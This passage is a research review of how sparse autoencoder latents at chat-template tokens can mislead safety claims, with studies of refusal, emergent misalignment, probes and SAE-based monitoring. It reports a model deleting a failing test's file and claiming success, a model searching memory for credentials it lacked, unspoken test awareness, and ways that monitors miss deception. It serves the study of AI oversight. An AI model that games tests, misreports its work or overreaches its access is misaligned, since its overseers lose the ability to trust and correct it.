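On chats, the chat SAE explained 81.2 per cent of the variance with 57 active latents per token, while the Pile SAE explained 75.4 per cent with 75. The gap was much wider for refusal. Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, using the last position of each prompt, which is presumably the newline after "assistant" in Qwen's format.

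They then ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average strength differed between the two sets of requests, and combined the directions of the top latents to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to beat a single latent from the chat SAE. The three highest-ranked latents from each SAE were:

| SAE's training text | Harmful minus harmless | Where the latent is most active in chats |
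|---|---|---|
| Chats | +1.55 | template tokens after a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chats | +0.92 | the same, often with sexual content |
| Chats | −0.79 | template tokens after a harmless request |
| The Pile | +1.18 | template tokens, often after the assistant's reply |
| The Pile | +0.99 | newlines and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| The Pile | −0.84 | template tokens after a harmless request |

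Both SAEs have latents for template tokens, but in this list only the chat SAE has latents clearly about harmful requests. A reader who saw the Pile SAE's second latent active before a reply might think the conversation was about chemistry. The Pile SAE seems to lack a latent that fits. Better labelling would not prevent the mistake, because the table's descriptions already come from chats.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for the Pile SAE to learn a separate latent for them, while harmful subjects in general are more common. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction fits this explanation, since it is often active at words such as "bomb" instead of at the template. Kissane and colleagues also removed the direction of each SAE's closest latent from every layer and position while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat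 SAE's latent prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, and clearly better than removing the Pile SAE's latent.

The text an SAE was trained on mattered more than which model its activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. An SAE trained on 100 million tokens of users' requests alone also did better than the Pile SAE. These results come from one very small model, with one SAE per training text, and the latents were interpreted only quickly. But Gemma Scope's 2024 chat SAEs were trained on web documents wrapped in a template in much the same way, so they may share the weakness.

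A label that correctly describes when a latent is active in a base model could also be wrong in the chat version, even if the latent's direction is still useful. Galichin and colleagues used the same SAE to find the 64 latents most responsive to harmful prompts in the chat and base versions of Gemma 2 2B, and only five latents were on both lists. Part of the difference may come from the format, since they gave the base model the prompts as plain text and took its activations from an ordinary newline.

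### What the active latents leave out

Even if every label is correct, the active latents may omit something important. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the reconstruction error contains. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$B^*=\arg\min_B\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx-(x-\hat{x})\rVert^2.$$

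In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this prediction explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error. A linear function of the activation also predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. Shrinkage does not explain the result, because the predicted errors did not simply point along the activations.

In the earlier refusal example, the activation was $(3,2)$ before a refusal and $(3,-2)$ before a normal answer, and the SAE reconstructed both as $(3,0)$. A matrix that keeps only the activation's second coordinate predicts both errors exactly. The SAE misses the same direction both times, so the lost information is systematic and easy to recover from the activation.

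A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, could tell the two cases apart. This makes probes a useful check on a list of latents. If a probe can detect a coming refusal at the last template token and no latent can, the information is probably in the error or spread over many latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE features at detecting whether Gemma 2 recognises a question as answerable.

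A larger dictionary may recover some of the missing information. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider, and they suspect that it contains features the SAE has not learned yet. The rest of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active latents was fixed. A new SAE left 59 per cent of the variance in this part unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and the latents it learned from this part were harder to label. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

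These measurements come from the Pile and leave out the first 200 positions of each text, so the shares may differ at template tokens. Repeating the regression at the last template token would be straightforward, but it would need many more conversations than the activation has dimensions, because otherwise the matrix could fit the errors by chance.

### Another seed, another set of latents

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights. They matched each latent to its closest counterpart in another SAE, and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of latents were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia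 160M, 42 per cent were shared, and about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one SAE after nine runs. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones.

Latents without a counterpart in the other SAE can still have good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, although its best match there had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So a clear label at a role token doesn't mean that another SAE of equal quality would contain the same latent. Agreement between two published SAEs can also mislead if they started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE did.

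Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found more overlap between runs. On average, a latent's direction reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Around half of the latents recurred in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. The 75 per cent does not contradict the 30 per cent from the Llama experiment, because the model and dictionary were smaller and a match needed only a similar decoder direction.

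The latents that recurred also did most of the work. Removing them harmed reconstruction and predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents lay in a region with fewer effective dimensions, and the region from one run closely fitted those from other runs. Different SAEs may thus find the same space but divide it differently. In three dimensions, one SAE could learn the directions

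$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1),$$

and another could learn

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

Every cosine similarity between the two sets of latents is either 2/3 or −1/3, so with a threshold of 0.7 they have no latent in common, even though they span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

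A shared space suggests that the SAE has found real structure, but the labels belong to single directions, which change across seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. None of these studies measured stability at chat template tokens. Massive activations there could make the most prominent latents even less stable, as Delisle and Tan found on plain text.

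### The conversation or the token?

At the newline before a reply, sparse training may favour the constant part of the activation over the part that depends on the user's message. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show why with a simple model. They treat an activation as a stable cue along one direction plus variation spread over many others:

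$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction, $g$ is the variation, and $a$ and $b$ set their strengths. If the dictionary has one latent for each of these perpendicular directions, an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda=1$, a cue of strength 10 is reduced to 9.5. Information about the message that is spread over 100 directions, with strength 0.2 in each, is lost. If the same information were concentrated in one direction, it would have strength 2 and be reduced to 1.5.

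Ma and colleagues had reasoning text in mind, where the cue might be the word "wait". At a template token such as a newline, the cue could be the token's identity. Under their model, an SAE would then represent the newline well but lose details of the request that are spread thinly across many directions. It would be more likely to capture a signal concentrated in one direction, as refusal seems to be.

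Their experiments suggest that labels based on contrasts between texts can be badly wrong. In 22 settings, they took the latents whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. Inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated between 45 and 90 per cent of these latents. For each of the remaining latents they analysed, a language model wrote text unrelated to reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased reasoning text so that it no longer activated the latent. No latent met all their criteria for representing reasoning. The criteria are strict, since a latent could fail them and still be a useful but imperfect representation of reasoning.

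SAEs trained on single tokens may be especially prone to learning latents that track surface patterns. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 latents at random from each of several SAEs for a base Qwen model. Only 17.2 per cent of the latents in a standard SAE tracked a stable meaning or function that a surface pattern could not explain, compared with 34.8 per cent in an SAE trained on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to whole chat turns. It attributes the low-level latents of ordinary SAEs to each token's activation having to encode its place in the context and what comes next. Averaging over a turn might give better latents for the conversation, but it cannot show what the model represents at a particular role token.

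A latent can also follow the conversation closely without having one fixed meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that the dense latents tracking a text's current subject come in pairs. The same pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

They tested 11 such pairs by steering the model towards one latent or the other. A second model then judged which latent's activating examples the output resembled. The judgement was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. If such a latent is active before a reply, a label drawn from other documents may describe the wrong subject. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they examined.

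### Hold the template fixed, then vary it

A simple experiment can show what a latent tracks. Keep the template and the length of the message fixed, change what the user asks, and record every latent's strength at each template position. Then keep the message and change the template, for instance by presenting the conversation as a plain transcript with "User:" and "Assistant:". Invented results for four latents at the last token before a reply might look like this:

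| Latent | Recipe, template | Malware, template | Recipe, transcript | Malware, transcript | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | the template token |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | the harmful subject |
| C | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | harm in a chat, or refusal |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | the start of a reply, or position |

The test needs both halves because latents B and C would look alike if only the message varied. To interpret C, a researcher would also have to check whether the model still refuses in the plain transcript, and include harmful requests that the model answers. Paraphrases of each request would show whether a latent depends on particular words. Recording the encoder's score before the threshold would help distinguish a latent just below its threshold from one that does not respond at all, which otherwise look the same. The test does not apply to the fixed opening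 tokens of a Gemma conversation.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Gemma 3 4B and the chat SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. They compared ordinary replies, replies in the role of four characters, and stories. They recorded latents at the five template tokens before the reply, and at "you" and "I" in the messages. They discarded latents that were about equally common in every setting. For the template tokens, they also dropped latents that stopped responding when they reworded the instruction, for example from "You are" to "Respond as".

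At layer 17, only 225 of 31,357 latents passed every filter. Some of the others may have done more than track the template, because a latent also had to be active in a large share of the samples and have a consistent effect in steering. The steering check alone was a weak filter, since 86 of 150 random directions also passed it.

Some of the surviving latents clearly depend on the conversation. One at layer 9 is mainly active at the newline before the reply. It was active in every sample where the user asked for a story and in at least 90 per cent of the role-play samples, but in only 7.7 per cent of ordinary samples and 20.5 per cent of samples that gave the model the opening of a story without asking for one. The latent therefore responds to what the user wants, and neither the newline nor the presence of a story is enough to explain its activity. Steering against it made the model sound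 more like an assistant describing a character than like the character itself.

Another 15 of the surviving latents gave other speakers traits of the assistant, such as offering help or claiming to be an AI. None of the random directions did this. This result and the interpretable chat-only latents that change replies when researchers add them are good evidence that latents at template tokens can carry real information about a conversation. In these cases, researchers trained or adapted their SAEs on chats and tested the latents on chats. Latents from a web-trained SAE can also control refusal, but Galichin and colleagues found them without relying on labels from web text.

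## What can go wrong when a safety claim rests on these positions?

Researchers use SAE latents as evidence that a model has detected a harmful request, is playing a villain or is treating the conversation as a possible test. This evidence can mislead in several ways. A latent can be inactive even when the model contains the relevant information, or active for an unrelated reason. An intervention can damage the model, and researchers can mistake the damage for the effect they were testing. Two models can also seem to differ only because the SAE fits one of them better. A claim that something is present can still hold despite a large reconstruction error if a separate experiment confirms it, but claims that something is absent rarely have such confirmation.

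### A case of each error

Anthropic describes a probable case of a silent latent in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the activations with an SAE and with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10 per cent of tokens. The SAE had active latents for rule-breaking and for harmful or illegal actions, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAE may have been too small to learn one. The case isn't certain, because verbalizer descriptions sometimes include made-up details, but someone who checked only the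 SAE latents would have seen no sign of grader awareness.

In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for latents that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best turned out to respond to question marks, which worked because the harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful requests were all instructions. In ordinary text this mistake is fairly easy to spot, because the latent is active at the punctuation itself. A latent at the end-of-turn marker could carry the same information from the question mark just before it, and its position would not show that it was responding to punctuation.

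Researchers who count only one kind of reply can easily mistake general damage to a model for a specific effect. Suppose a model stops refusing harmful requests after researchers replace its activations at the template tokens with an SAE's reconstructions. The SAE may have lost the information about harm, or the altered activations may make the model ramble, and the number of refusals would fall either way.

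*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar problem with fine-tuning. Some replies from models fine-tuned on human-written data counted as malicious even when the data was harmless. After training on ordinary Python functions, one model gave malicious replies 2 per cent of the time and incoherent ones 8 per cent of the time. Across models, the two rates rose together. The researchers suspect that something was garbling the output and that a few garbled replies passed as coherent and malicious.

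A difference in SAE fit can look like a difference between models. For example, a chat model might represent a concept with strength 10 along the direction of a latent whose threshold is 9. If further training turns the concept's direction by 30 degrees without weakening it, the encoder computes $10\cos 30^\circ\approx 8.7$. This is below the threshold, so the latent doesn't activate, and a comparison of active latents would suggest that training removed the concept. Shortening a template token's vector by 15 per cent would have the same effect. The L1 crosscoder is a real example, since two thirds of the latents that seemed unique to the chat model were artefacts of its penalty.

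### OpenAI's toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues mainly study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad data from a narrow domain makes it malicious in general. For example, after fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They wanted to know which latents become more active in such models.

They trained their SAE on middle-layer residual stream activations from GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. It has 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They then applied it to conversations with chat versions of GPT-4o, but their description of the SAE gives no reconstruction error for these conversations or for the role tokens in them.

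To rank the latents, they averaged each one's activation over all tokens of the evaluation chats except the system message, before and after fine-tuning. They don't mention leaving out template tokens, which could strongly affect the average in short chats. One of the 44 test prompts, "hey I feel bored", is about four tokens long, and Qwen's chat format would add eight template tokens before the reply, or two thirds of the total. If the average included a reply of 200 tokens, the template's share would fall to about 4 per cent. We can't tell from the ranking whether a latent became more active on the template tokens or on the words.

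The main evidence comes from steering. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 latents with large rises and added each one's direction to the activations at every token. For the 40 with the strongest effect, they tried a range of strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of replies were incoherent, to avoid mistaking damage to the model for an effect of the latent. They ended up with ten latents and call the strongest the toxic persona latent. In pretraining documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the misaligned models.

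Steering keeps whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, because it doesn't replace the original activation. The result would therefore hold even if the SAE reconstructed these chats badly. The same is true of an experiment on the fine-tuning data, in which steering with the toxic persona latent made the original model better at predicting every dataset of incorrect advice and worse at predicting nearly every dataset of correct advice. This helps explain why training on bad advice would strengthen the latent.

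Other checks depend on the latent's activation but not on a good reconstruction. The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from models fine-tuned on correct advice, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the rise. However, the researchers had selected latents for their average rise in nine of the misaligned models, so this separation is less impressive.

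A more independent test used other data. Wang and colleagues used the latent's peak activation to distinguish jailbreaks that give the model a transgressive persona from harmless requests. The AUROC was 0.96, and it was 0.93 when they compared the persona jailbreaks with other kinds of jailbreak. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

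These checks are good evidence that the latent's direction influences malicious behaviour in GPT-4o, but they don't show that the ten latents account for everything fine-tuning changed. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because they knew which behaviour to look for, a language model could easily grade it, and the brief fine-tuning probably left most representations similar. They say researchers might need other tools, such as crosscoders, after longer training.

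### Harmful intent at the end-of-turn marker

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a task with known answers. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 unfamiliar ones from other datasets, with other jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they put some harmful text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

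A linear probe on the raw activations at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents could not fit even the training prompts well. Probes that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe with only a few latents would be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data.

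The researchers compared two ways of reading a prompt. One took the highest value over all its tokens, and the other used only the end-of-turn marker. The marker worked about as well, and they suspect that the model gathers information about harm there. It was still possible that the SAE had lost this information, so they also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. The table shows how far the AUROC fell below that of a probe on raw activations:

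| SAE | Loss on familiar test prompts | Loss on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the original SAE's reconstructions gives the harmless request the higher score in about 5 per cent of harmful–harmless pairs, compared with about 0.1 per cent for a probe on raw activations. Tests on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the SAE kept nearly all the information about harm. Perhaps familiar prompts contain other cues that survive reconstruction and that a probe can use instead. The post doesn't specify whether the scores in the table come from the marker or from the whole prompt, so they can't be treated as a measure of only what the SAE loses at a template token.

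Smith and colleagues suspected that the original SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained on web documents formatted as user messages. Fine-tuning on real chats closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and raw probes, but the table shows that the loss for reconstructions on unfamiliar prompts fell by only a fifth. Training new SAEs entirely on chats was no better than fine-tuning. Resetting some of the latents first did not clearly help, and neither did including the probe's prompts in the SAE's training data. The training text matters, as the earlier refusal experiments also showed, but chat data did not solve the problem here.

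Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing research, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. These are fair objections to the results for probes that use one or 20 latents, but they don't apply to the reconstruction test, because a perfect SAE would return the original activation and the probe would perform just as well on it.

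The SAE did help the raw probes somewhat, since the researchers had used its latents to find and remove misleading cues such as the question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could detect such cues about as well. In a post about that work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

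*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that use activations at the last template token before the reply to detect when fine-tuning has made a chat model misaligned. A monitor using seven directions computed from raw activations, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, missed 1.8 per cent of 217 dangerous checkpoints, while the best SAE-based monitor missed 31.8 per cent.

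That SAE was small, and the researchers had chosen the seven traits specifically for this task. When the monitor used directions for seven unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9 per cent, slightly more than with the SAE. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about large SAEs adapted to chats, but it does show how much a monitor can miss at a template token even when the activations contain a usable signal.

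### Audits and system cards

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams' tools included SAEs, but Marks later said that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline. Marks's main conclusion is that the training data was easier to understand than expected without looking inside the model. Success in the game is therefore weak evidence that the SAE's latents were accurate, regardless of which tokens the teams examined.

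Anthropic also used SAE latents in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and expanded their use with Claude Mythos Preview. It trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the layers of a Mythos Preview version from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. It selected latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, recorded each latent's highest activation in a transcript, and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude-based system then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those where a latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model writing fiction. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups.

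Anthropic's published examples show latents that are active while the model reasons, writes code or runs commands. In one, a latent for strategic manipulation is active while the model searches for files with grading criteria. None of these examples depends on a latent at a role token. Template tokens could still affect the monitoring, because Anthropic doesn't mention excluding them when it takes each latent's maximum. If a latent has a strength of 50 at every turn marker and 20 when the model deceives someone, its maximum is always 50 and the deception goes unnoticed.

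Anthropic used the verbalizer to read a role position. In its transcripts, "Assistant:" marks the start of the model's turn, and the company says the model often stores information about its coming reply at the colon. Anthropic combined the verbalizer's descriptions with the model's own text and found awareness of a test in 7.6 per cent of turns in its behavioural audits. In most of these turns, the model did not mention a test. A linear probe for the same kind of awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so reading activations without an SAE is also uncertain.

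Anthropic checked some latents by steering, and one result shows why researchers should steer in both directions. The model had searched a running program's memory for credentials it lacked. Strengthening and weakening a latent for unsafe and risky code both reduced this search, at strengths that left the text coherent. Anthropic counted refusals separately, which showed that strengthening the latent made the model refuse, while weakening it made the model stick to ordinary methods. A researcher who only strengthened the latent would conclude that it discourages the search, the opposite of what they would conclude from only weakening it.

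A real effect can also have more than one explanation. When Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared similar interventions with control vectors from neutral sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving and another about a train leaving. The control vectors had smaller or statistically unclear effects, so disturbance from steering alone probably doesn't explain the increase in cooperation with misuse. These interventions used vectors from contrasting prompts, but the same control would work for SAE latents.

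Comparing versions of a model is harder. Anthropic found that steering with the same latent often had different effects at different stages of post-training. So a latent that becomes more active during training may not cause more of the behaviour it caused earlier.

### When a latent is only a lead

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these problems. Marks describes SAEs as a sophisticated clustering tool with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, and argues that even vague interpretability can be useful. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's researchers typically start with transcripts that show worrying behaviour, look for important active latents and then investigate these further. Used this way, a latent can be a good lead even if the reconstruction error is high.

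This defence works for the claim that adding the toxic persona direction makes GPT-4o malicious, because the steering experiment tests that directly. It doesn't work as well for the claim that the model represents a villain at the word "assistant", because adding a direction at every token can change the reply even if the direction was originally absent at that word. To support this narrower claim, researchers could use the earlier test with varied messages and a fixed template, then intervene at that token alone. They also need random directions as a control, since more than half of the random directions passed the steering check in the role-play study of Gemma 3.

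Claims of absence can't be tested by steering, because there is no candidate latent to steer with. Suppose a safety report claims that the model was not planning to deceive the user because no latent for deception was active before the reply. The dictionary may lack the concept, the latent's activation may be just below the threshold, or the information may be spread over latents with other labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a dictionary can miss most features. On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

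A short calculation shows how little a silent latent may prove. Assume a 10 per cent chance that the model is representing deception, and an SAE that detects it in a fraction $r$ of such cases and never gives a false alarm. After a silent reading, the chance that the model is representing deception is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-r)}{0.1\,(1-r)+0.9}.$$

The chance falls to 0.6 per cent if $r=0.95$, but only to 9.2 per cent if $r=0.09$, in which case we learn almost nothing from the reading. The recovery rate on artificial data may be a poor guide to deception in a chat model, but none of these studies measured $r$ at a template token.

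Other evidence can make a latent's inactivity more informative. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent was not very active in the models they had fine-tuned on human-written data, and they don't believe those models' malicious replies were emergent misalignment. The latent's low activity alone would be weak evidence for that view, but malicious replies were also strongly linked to incoherent ones, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the SAE.

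### What a safety report should disclose

Readers need at least four facts to judge a claim based on latents: what the SAE learned from, which positions the researchers read, how large the error was there, and how well raw activations do at the same task. The table shows what the three main examples provide:

| | Wang and colleagues | Smith and colleagues | Anthropic, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
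| SAE training data | base model, pretraining documents | web documents, then chats | version from post-training, text not stated |
| Positions read | average over all tokens except the system message | maximum over the prompt, or end-of-turn marker | maximum over the transcript, and individual tokens |
| Reconstruction error at template tokens | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Raw-activation baseline | simpler methods mentioned, without scores | linear probes on the same task | probe for evaluation awareness, but no direct comparison with latents |

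If a safety claim concerns role tokens, the report should give the error and the effect of splicing for each template position separately, because an average or maximum over a whole chat isn't specific enough. The raw-activation probe should read the same token as the SAE, and both need a test on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues found nearly all of the loss. If the claim compares two models, the report should give the error for both.

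A claim that a concept is absent also requires an estimate of how often the latents detect it when it is present. Researchers could collect conversations in which the model is known to represent the concept, for example from separate experiments, and count how often the latents are active at the chosen token. If the latents detect the concept in all of 100 independent cases, the true miss rate is probably below 3 per cent, because a 3 per cent rate would produce at least one miss about 95 per cent of the time. This limit applies only to cases similar to those tested.
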